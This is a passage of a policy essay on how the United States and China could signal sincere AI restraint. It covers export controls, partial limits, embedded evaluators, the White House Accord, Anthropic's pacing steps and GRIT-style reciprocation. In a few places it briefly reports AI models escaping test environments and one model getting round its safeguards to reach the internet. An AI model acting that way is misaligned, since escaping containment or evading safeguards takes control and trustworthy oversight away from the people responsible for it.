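Such cuts can also be informative without being dangerous. Warheads beyond the number needed for retaliation are worth little to a state that wants only to deter, but a great deal to one that hopes to destroy its enemy's weapons and win a war. Giving them up can therefore signal peaceful aims, because an aggressive state would lose much more by doing so. Nobody has identified a comparable level of AI that would be enough for safety, beyond which only an ambitious government would want more. Parrack's surplus of AI systems for defence is an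 attempt at one, but a thousand weaker systems might all miss a flaw that one better system finds.

There is some evidence against Brose's claim that a state cannot recover a lost lead. If leads already compounded, China should have fallen further behind each year since 2023, and it has not. Leads may not have begun to compound yet, so this evidence is more reassuring about slowing down now than about slowing down once AI does most of the research. Even if the United States lost the AI race, its nuclear weapons would protect it from the worst consequences unless China's AI could defeat them, which Fearon doubts.

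### Restraint combined with export controls

If export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, the United States can slow down and lose less of its lead. Alexander considers these controls far more important than any safety rule. In a projection he cites from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling advanced chips to China directly would cut the advantage to about two times. If the advantage of individual companies shrank in proportion, Parrack's ratio of 3.5 would fall to 0.8, and the leading American lab would have less computing power than its Chinese counterpart.

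*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite American export controls, and reports that Washington had begun to tighten the controls.

Tighter controls also change what Chinese officials can conclude from a slowdown. If the controls cut China's progress to 60% of the American top speed, the American lead would grow from eight months to 12.8 after a year of racing, but shrink to 8 + (0.5 − 0.6) × 12 = 6.8 months after a year at half speed. If the controls were already in place, Chinese officials could compare 6.8 months with 12.8 and conclude that Washington had given up six months of lead that an ambitious government would have taken. If Washington introduced both policies together, they could instead compare 6.8 months with the original eight. A reduction of only 1.2 months would support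 the suspicion that Washington was trying to freeze its lead.

A government that wants its restraint to persuade a rival should therefore avoid announcing new controls at the same time. It would be tempted to announce them, though, because they would help it win support for the slowdown in Congress.

An ambitious government could impose the controls to weaken its rival, and a fearful one could impose them to limit the chips in laboratories it cannot inspect. Anthropic gives a reason that suits both. In scenarios for 2028, it argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its advantage in computing power. This resembles Bessent's view that American strength leads China to negotiate. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

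Lifting the controls would be a major sacrifice, because the United States could not easily recover the chips once it had sold them. But a fearful government might dislike it even more than an ambitious one would, since the chips would speed up the research it was afraid of. A promise not to tighten the controls further would avoid that problem. Salib proposes a deal of this kind, which would give China something it values without sending it more chips. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and called a middle course more likely.

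### When the country behind holds back

China could also go first, which would remove the main American objection. If China ran at half speed for a year while the United States stayed at full speed, the American lead would grow from eight months to 14. The United States could then do the same and still be eight months ahead. A fearful American government would have little excuse to refuse, although an ambitious one would keep the 14-month lead.

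American officials might doubt that China had given anything up. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that American export controls and a lack of capital left Chinese labs short of computing power. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Alexander describes China's strategy as following quickly behind American models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government with that strategy could promise not to build the world's largest models and lose almost nothing.

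A limit on copying would be harder to fake. If copying supplies half of China's progress, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would widen the American lead by six months in a year, as much as halving the speed of all Chinese AI research. An ambitious government trying to catch up would be reluctant to do that. Beijing would first have to acknowledge that its companies had been copying. But American companies could check the result by watching for the millions of queries to stop.

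## Limits on only part of AI development

A partial limit restricts one part of AI development and leaves the rest free, as a ban on copying American models would. Governments accept partial limits more easily than a halt, but an ambitious government could continue with everything else. A partial limit is therefore good evidence of fear only if an ambitious government would lose more from it than a fearful one would, and the rival can see it. How long a government can maintain the limit depends on how much of its lead it loses each month.

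A partial limit can be better evidence than a complete halt. In the earlier example, each month of a halt lowered a fearful government's payoff by 1 point and an ambitious one's by 3, and only a pause of three to six months could show which kind of government was pausing. Suppose that 0.5 points of each loss came from lost sales and services, which matter equally to both kinds of government. If companies may keep selling the AI they already have, the monthly losses fall to 0.5 and 2.5. The shortest convincing limit is then 9/2.5 = 3.6 months, and the longest that a fearful government will accept is 6/0.5 = 12 months. The range is wider because the remaining loss is mostly position in the race, which the ambitious government values more.

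Restricting sales while leaving research free can widen a country's lead over its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. A government that wants to stay ahead might willingly impose the same policy on every company. The country's researchers would still have the best models, while Chinese companies, which can copy only what they can query, would fall further behind.

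### Five limits compared

The table compares five partial limits. The figures for lead are rough and depend on the assumptions given below it.

| Limit | Does an ambitious government lose more? | Can the rival see it? | Lead used up per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving research computing, with deployment left free | Yes | Hardly at all | About 0.3 months |
| A ceiling on the size of training runs | Yes, if companies want larger runs | Partly, from the models they release | 0 to 0.5 months |
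| No new data centres | Somewhat, but both lose economic growth | Yes | Almost none in the first year, then more |
| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Hardly | It can see that they are there, but not all they find | Almost none |
| Renouncing AI that builds its successors unaided | Yes, once such AI is possible | Not without insiders | None at first, then possibly the whole lead |

The cap on research computing is the closest to the example above. Under the square-root rule, halving research computing loses about 0.3 months of lead each month, so it would take about a year under the cap to lose the 3.6 months needed to make it convincing. Its weakness is that outsiders can't see it, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, and the building looks the same from above. A government could also lift the cap overnight, giving very little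 warning to a rival that had slowed down in response.

A ceiling on the size of training runs does not reduce the American lead if companies were not planning larger runs. If larger runs would have supplied half of all progress, the ceiling shortens the lead by at most half a month for each month it lasts. The United States would also learn little about China from a ceiling set at the size of the largest American runs, because Chinese companies are not yet training models that large.

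A ban on new data centres is much easier to see, because building sites, power lines and orders for chips are hard to hide. It is also slow to reverse. A rival would notice new construction long before the first chips were running, so it could safely adopt its own limit in response. But a ban does little at first, since existing data centres keep running. If both countries would otherwise double their computing power every year, a ban in the United States alone would reduce a nine-to-one American advantage to 4.5 to one after a year and 2.25 to one after two, and eliminate it after a little more than three. Both kinds of government would also lose the jobs and services that the buildings would have supplied, which narrows the difference between them. And Chinese officials might attribute the ban to electricity shortages or local protests.

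In theory, renouncing a particular capability looks like the best partial limit. If a fearful government regards a capability as too dangerous to have, it loses nothing by giving it up and will do so indefinitely, whereas an ambitious government might want that capability more than any other. But AI capabilities, such as attacking and defending computer networks, rarely come separately, and a rival could never be sure that a general model lacked the forbidden skill.

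AI that designs and trains its own successors without human help may be an exception, because it is a way of developing AI as well as a capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He also points out that companies have used models for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently, so any rule has to draw a line somewhere. A government that renounced only full recursive self-improvement would give up nothing until AI was capable of it.

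### Substitution

When a government limits one activity, companies can move their effort to another. They will make this substitution even if the government is sincere, because they still have competitors. Under a limit on the size of training runs, they could train several smaller models, train a model further on specific tasks after its main run, or let a finished model use more computing power on each question. Under a ban on new data centres, they could build abroad, put better chips into old buildings, or shift computing power from customers to researchers. Under a cap on research computing, they could describe an experiment as a service to a customer.

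If an ambitious government could recover a share m of the progress it appeared to give up, its monthly loss in the example with sales left free would fall from 2.5 points to 2.5(1 − m). Assume that a fearful government does not try this, so it still loses 0.5. With m at 0.6, the ambitious government loses 1 point a month and the shortest convincing limit rises from 3.6 months to nine, which leaves a range of nine to 12 months. With m at 0.7, the shortest convincing limit rises to 12 months and the range closes.

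The rival has to judge a limit by how much of the lost progress an ambitious government could make up elsewhere, whether or not this government is doing so. A fearful government therefore gains little by privately asking its companies to respect the spirit of the rule. It has to close off the alternatives in a way the rival can check. One way is to combine limits with different gaps. A ban on new data centres alone would let companies move existing computing power into research, and a cap on research computing alone would let them build as much as they liked and switch it to research later. Together, the two limits would leave companies fewer ways to shift their effort, and the rival could see at least one of the limits.

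### Outside evaluators and what they can prove

Evaluators are outside experts who test a company's models and check its safety work. Embedded evaluators do this from inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee. They could make a hidden limit visible, though they don't slow development themselves. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026, it acknowledged that leading laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

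Anthropic has since tried the idea. In October it gave six employees of METR, the testing organisation, workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Earlier terms were much tighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

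The new access produced at least one finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's decision to publish this is evidence that it was not simply flattering the company.

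Even so, outsiders could check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the removal. The same problem would affect any attempt to prove a slowdown to China. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company regards as too commercially sensitive to publish. Chinese officials would most want to see those facts, since they would show whether research had really slowed, but they would also help Chinese companies catch up.

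An evaluator could avoid some of this by publishing the answer to a narrow question, such as whether research computing had stayed below a cap. The answer would reveal few secrets, but Chinese officials would have to trust whoever gave it. METR is an American nonprofit, and Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. An evaluator from a third country might persuade Beijing more easily, but an ambitious government would be more reluctant to let one in.

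The planned spending is no better as evidence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share averages about $200 million a year, roughly 2% of its annual commitment under its computing deal with Amazon.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies agreed to set up:

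1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

A company could do all of this while doubling its research budget, because none of the layers limits how fast it works or how much computing power it uses. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding, but a signatory that ignores it faces no penalty. In Fearon's terms, it neither sinks costs nor ties hands.

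The list of signatories suggests that the accord asked for little. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed it even though a slowdown would leave Nvidia's chips unsold and he had dissented when other industry leaders endorsed a slower pace earlier that month. The rival would see the signatures but not necessarily the audit findings, since the auditors report to the audited company's own board.

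A Chinese official who compared the accord with the alternatives might even trust Washington less. Suppose, using invented figures, that after industry leaders had asked for a slowdown, 40% of fearful governments and 90% of ambitious ones would have settled for a voluntary accord. An official whose trust was 0.5 would then lower it to 0.31. But a fearful government might settle for an accord because it could not get a law through Congress or was too worried about China to pass one. The signatories also read the document differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

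The accord revealed more about the danger than about American intentions. One clause commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models had escaped from test environments, including four cases reported by Anthropic. Beijing could learn from those disclosures that American companies were having trouble controlling their systems.

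### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had proposed a more demanding plan with three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally but left slowing development to the other two, which require agreement from other companies or governments.

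The one unilateral step, admitting evaluators, therefore gave up the least. A company that wanted only to win could admit them as easily as a frightened one, especially if it could remove secrets from their reports. But taking this step first makes some sense, because a promise to slow down is worth little until somebody can check it. Amodei described evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

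He also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Chinese readers could conclude that he did not want the United States to give up its lead. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, supporting a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). An offer with such a condition requires no sacrifice until the others accept it.

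### What Anthropic has done since

On 30 November Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers.

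The delay is the better evidence of the two. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Amodei stressed that no accident had prompted it, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September after a model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Moving senior researchers to security also limits substitution somewhat, because they cannot spend the six weeks finding other ways to make models more capable. But outsiders have to take the company's word for most of this, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei called the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

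Anthropic's 14-day wait slows research much less than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days loses (g − 1) × W days of work at the old speed. The table shows the loss for each new model under this wait and under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require at first.

| Length of wait | New model makes research 1.2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
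|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 90 days |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even on generous assumptions, Anthropic's policy would delay the arrival of an AI the company can no longer stop by only 84 days. The calculation assumes that such an AI is six model generations away and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

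Safety and security researchers may use the new model during the wait, which creates another loophole because some of their work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also makes it more useful. Only someone inside the company could judge which purpose an experiment served.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had sold its shares to the public at $83 earlier in November, and they had dipped below that price the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, they rose about 8% to $98.85. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, and a share price does not measure months lost to a competitor, but the rise gives a rival no proof that Anthropic made a sacrifice.

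### Why a company's restraint is different

Amodei argued that six weeks was a lot to give up when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about Anthropic, but the United States would lose much less. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory and another American company is seven months ahead. A six-week delay would cut Anthropic's lead to about 6.6 months, but the American lead would fall only to seven. Even if Anthropic stopped for a year, the American lead would stay at seven months as long as the other company kept going. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

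A company's restraint is therefore fairly safe for its country, but Chinese officials can learn only about the company's aims from it, and even those remain uncertain. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a reputation for responsible practices attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and competitors copy the practices to keep up. If that is right, an ambitious company has commercial reasons to look careful whether or not rivals slow down in return.

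Companies also can't easily act together. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A government could order every company to slow down and punish any that cheat. Some object that China would benefit. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter export controls.

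A legal waiting period would test a government more seriously than the accord did. An inspector could record the dates when it starts and ends, and it would set an ambitious government back more as AI took over more of the research. If a new frontier model came out every four months and each made research 1.2 times as fast as the previous one did, a 90-day wait would use up about 0.15 months of lead per month. If each model doubled the speed, the wait would use up about 0.75 months of lead per month, and an eight-month lead would be gone in less than a year.

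## Limits that depend on what the rival does

A legal waiting period would use up part of the American lead whatever China did. A government can reduce that risk with a conditional limit, which starts, continues or ends according to what its rival does. It could offer to stop if the rival stops, or stop at once and resume on a set date unless the rival has joined in. It could also take a small step and wait for a reply before taking a larger one, or leave money with a third party and forfeit it if it breaks its promise. But these conditions would protect an ambitious government too, so making a limit safer in this way often makes it weaker evidence of fear.

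### Offers to stop if the rival stops

A government that offers a mutual halt gives up nothing until the rival accepts. If it expects a refusal, it can make the offer even if it does not want a halt, look responsible at home, and blame the rival for the race.

Acceptance might not hurt an ambitious government either. In the prisoner's dilemma scores used earlier, two ambitious governments score 1 each if both hold back and 0 each if both race, so each would welcome a halt that both sides kept, though it would prefer that only the rival halted. The offer is a risk only for an ambitious government that expects to win the race.

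Suppose such a government would lose 6 points if both countries really stopped, and that it thinks the rival will accept with probability r. Making the offer then lowers its expected score by 6r. Suppose also that ambitious governments gain between 0 and 3 points from looking frightened, with every value equally common, and that all fearful governments make the offer. The last column gives the trust of a rival that started at 0.5.

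| Chance of acceptance, r | Expected loss to an ambitious government | Share of ambitious governments that make the offer | Rival's trust after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0% | 1.00 |

The offer's value as evidence depends on the answer the sender expected. A government that has refused every proposal so far will learn almost nothing from the next one, because the sender would have expected another refusal.

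Verification can raise r. Suppose a fearful Chinese government has trust of 0.6 in Washington. If American cheating could go unnoticed for so long that China's loss from being exploited, L, would be 7, China needs trust of 7/8 and will refuse. If inspectors would notice soon enough to cut L to 1, it needs only 1/2 and will accept. Inspections also make it harder for an ambitious government to sign its own deal and then race in secret, so an offer with a workable inspection plan is better evidence of fear than the same offer without one. An offer is weaker evidence if its terms are ones the government knows its rival will refuse, because the government then risks little by making it.

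### Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that builds its own successors, and said that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively. It would support a pause only if several laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on one another. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons why this would be hard to arrange: governments took decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms treaties, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

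By Anthropic's own account, then, nobody was yet in a position to accept. With r close to zero, a company that wanted only to win could have published the same call, and a frightened company with competitors probably would have too, so the call is weak evidence either way. It also had no clear recipient. Goldstein points out that the word "China" does not appear in Anthropic's discussion of how to manage the transition, and thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards largely because they would reduce America's lead.

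After the July accidents, the companies spoke more urgently but kept the same form of offer. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible, and quotes a similar statement by OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies had paused training after the accidents and then largely restarted it. A company could make such an offer more informative by working to make acceptance more likely, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a modest start.

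### The charge of unilateral disarmament

Critics often answer calls for a pause by saying that America must not disarm while China races. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* imagines an argument in which a supporter keeps proposing a bilateral pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. It quotes three real advocates to show that the opponent is attacking a proposal they aren't making. The campaign group Pause AI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that no country would fall behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. He focuses on America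 because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down.

The charge is plainly wrong about these three limits. A better objection is that a mutual pause would become unilateral if China cheated, and the supporter in the dialogue takes that seriously. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, less intrusively than inspectors monitor nuclear sites. The two governments could also agree in advance on what event would start a pause and what evidence of control would end it, and companies could keep running their existing models during the pause. Whether the monitoring would work is an open question, but that doubt doesn't make a mutual pause a surrender.

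The post also says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. Häggström is close to an exception, but his criticism of Anthropic concerned a company, not a country. A government that adopted the advocates' position and offered only a mutual pause would be safe from exploitation, but its rival would learn little about its motives as long as both sides expected a refusal.

### Limits that lapse unless the rival matches them

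A government can give stronger evidence by stopping first and setting a date on which it will resume. Gorbachev did this with nuclear tests in 1985. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, he wrote to President Reagan on 10 June to propose a moratorium. On 28 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also stopped.

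An end date limits the loss, but a halt that ends too soon doesn't show that a government is acting out of fear. In the earlier example, a two-month halt would lower a fearful government's score by just 2 points, but only halts of three to six months distinguished the two kinds of government.

These figures assume that a convincing halt will certainly bring a response. If the sender thinks the probability of a response is only q, an ambitious government will copy any halt shorter than 3q months, and a fearful government will be willing to make any halt shorter than 6q months. At q = 0.5, a halt of between one and a half and three months would distinguish the two. An unlikely response makes an offer worthless as evidence, because the sender expects to give up nothing, but it makes a halt that has already begun more convincing, because the sender bears the loss anyway.

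With a lapse date, the rival also has to start deciding while most of the halt is still only a promise. Renewing the halt monthly avoids this. Suppose that each month 90% of fearful governments still holding back continue, but only 45% of ambitious ones do. A rival that started with trust of 0.3 should revise it as follows.

| Months of halt completed | Rival's trust | What remains of an eight-month lead |
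|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 8 months |
| 1 | 0.46 | 7 months |
| 2 | 0.63 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.77 | 5 months |
| 4 | 0.87 | 4 months |
| 5 | 0.93 | 3 months |

A rival that needed a trust level of 1/2 would respond after two months, and one that needed 7/8 would respond after five. The sender can stop whenever it decides that no reply is coming, so it doesn't have to commit to all five months at the start.

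The weakness is that an ambitious government might guess when China will respond. If it knew that China would respond after two months, it would keep up its restraint for exactly two months, and the figures in the table would no longer apply. Chinese officials would therefore be better off not announcing how much evidence they need, although a fearful American government would badly want to know.

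Monthly renewal also protects both sides once the rival has joined, because neither has promised more than the current month. A cheat would still gain the time it took the other side to notice. If detection took two months, a cheat could get up to three months ahead before the other side resumed work.

The United States kept testing after Gorbachev's announcement, but Moscow extended its halt several times before resuming testing in February 1987. Each extension was a further sacrifice that the original announcement had not required. The value of such sacrifices depends on timing, however. Bidgood and Revill recommend acting when both sides are at a similar stage of military modernisation, because a state that has just finished its own programme gives up little by calling for a halt. An AI company that paused the day after finishing a large training run would likewise be suspected of giving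 up little.

Their other advice is harder to reconcile with a lapse date. They suggest winning a reply with steps that are costly and difficult to reverse, and they warn that the flexibility of unilateral measures can lead to a destabilising change of policy. A halt that expires automatically is easy to reverse. A government could partly reconcile the two by letting the halt lapse but making some of its effects slow to undo, for example by cancelling orders for research chips.

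A limit that fails may still do some good while it lasts. In an annex to the study, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that Russia's 2019 moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which has since ended, somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. NATO had dismissed the moratorium because it said Russia had already deployed such missiles, so the example is better evidence that a limit can slow an arms race than that it can build trust.

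### Small steps that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual method in 1962, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and thought of it as an arms race in reverse. A government using it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It declares publicly that it wants to reduce tension.
2. It announces a specific conciliatory step, and carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything.
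3. It invites a reply but lets the rival choose the form.
4. If the rival replies, it takes a larger step.
5. If the rival exploits the step, it retaliates to a limited degree and then returns to conciliation.

*Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013), by the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, explains that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. Bunn's main example is President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book and announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and the two countries soon agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They also made matching cuts to their production of nuclear material, their defence budgets and their troops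 in central Europe.

Kennedy had unusually good conditions for unilateral restraint. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, both could continue testing underground, and both had just been through the Cuban missile crisis. The United States could also have resumed atmospheric testing without having lost much by pausing.

That last condition is missing in AI, because a month of lost research stays lost. Suppose that the United States proposed matching halts of two weeks, one month, two months and four months. If China matched the first three and secretly raced through the fourth, the American lead would shrink by four months, all of it during the last halt. The loss depends on the largest unmatched step, and an ambitious rival would wait for that step. Doubling the length each time is probably too fast as well. At a trust of 0.3, the range derived from Kydd's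 game requires a first step at least 0.6 times as large as the main one, but each halt here is only half as long as the next.

Osgood's rule that the rival may choose its own reply suits two countries with different strengths. For example, the United States could delay a training run and China could stop its companies from copying American models. Each would give up something it valued, and neither would have to argue that the two sacrifices were identical.

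### What the laboratory tests found

Psychologists tested GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma, played for 30 rounds against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had programmed. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals face one of four strategies:

- GRIT, with a general statement of intent, announcements of specific choices and some retaliation.
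- A competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive.
- Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, without any messages.
- A control that cooperated half the time.

GRIT produced more cooperation than the other programmed strategies, from both groups and individuals. Earlier research had found groups less conciliatory, so the group result is relevant to governments, which decide as groups. In the last ten rounds, all four programmed opponents cooperated consistently and without announcements, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. GRIT may therefore work mainly while a player is still using it.

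In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. They then played a programmed opponent that cooperated half the time for ten rounds and used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation for the next ten. Only GRIT drew cooperation, from competitors as well as cooperators.

This is encouraging for a government that wants a rival to hold back, and it suggests avoiding unconditional gestures. A halt with no prospect of ending resembles unconditional cooperation, and silently matching whatever the rival does resembles tit-for-tat, both of which failed. Players seem to have needed both an explanation of what their opponent was doing and a reason not to exploit that opponent.

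If competitors also cooperate under GRIT, a rival's cooperation is poor evidence that it is fearful, because it may have calculated that cooperating serves its interests for now. A government could accept this while the stakes stayed the same, since it would be getting the behaviour it wanted, but it should not assume that the rival would still cooperate after a much larger step.

In the experiments, as in Kydd's game, a player who had been exploited also faced the same choice again in the next round, which might not happen in an AI race. There were only about 29 people for each of the three strategies, 87 in total.

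### Deposits

Patell and Guest propose an escrow, held by a third party, to back a promise not to abuse powerful AI. The same arrangement could back a promise to pause. If breaking the promise would gain an ambitious government 3 points and the third party was certain to notice, a deposit worth at least 3 would deter it. The deposit would have to be worth 6 if the chance of being caught was 50%, and 12 if it was 25%, so better inspections would allow a smaller deposit.

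Unlike the other three forms, a deposit mostly works without revealing anyone's motives. In Patell and Guest's model, it separates restrained governments from aggressive ones only in the special case where an aggressive government would rather fight at once than leave its future advantage unused.

They see three difficulties. The first is when to return the deposit, because an aggressive government could behave well until it got its assets back and then break its word. To solve this, they propose a deposit that the owner can keep using indefinitely. The United States could house many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

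The second difficulty is the size of the deposit. An amount that would deter an ambitious government may be too large for any legislature to approve, and economic growth could later make it trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips would hold their deterrent value better than money in one respect, since losing them would slow the owner's AI research, but they age quickly, so the owner would have to keep replacing them.

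A government with overwhelming power might take its deposited chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack. The aggressor would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

The United States could also use the deposited chips to break a pause, so the host would need to know whether they were serving customers or training a new model. China would have an incentive to fake evidence of a breach, and the larger the deposit, the surer Washington would want to be that nobody could fake it.

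The United Nations resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. Any participant could report a serious breach, and sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No single country could block the penalty by withholding its vote. An escrow agreement could use a similar default, with the host keeping the chips unless both governments agreed to release them. But Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they are not sure it should.

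### Threats in place of deposits

Salib proposes threatening to throttle trade with China if it refuses to sign a pacing deal. Unlike proof of fear, this threat could work on an ambitious rival. In the prisoner's dilemma scores, such a rival gets 2 points by racing while the other country holds back and 1 point if both hold back. A trade penalty worth more than 1 point would change the rival's choice if the penalty were certain. If Beijing saw only a 25% chance that Washington would carry out the threat, the penalty would have to be worth more than 4 points.

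Recent history gives Beijing reason to doubt that Washington would carry out such a threat. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the two countries escalated trade and technology restrictions during 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of the year, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. A government that would not risk the truce over spying might not risk it over pacing. It might if it were frightened enough, so carrying out the threat, at real expense to American importers, would be some evidence of fear.

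Salib also expects China to object to permanent second place, and a threat doesn't address that objection. If the United States is eight months ahead and both countries stop on the same day, it will still be eight months ahead when they resume. A deal could instead have the United States stop four months before China, which would halve the gap. This would combine a threat with a lapsing limit, because the United States would halt first, then resume and restrict trade if China failed to stop on the agreed date.

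### The talks between Washington and Beijing

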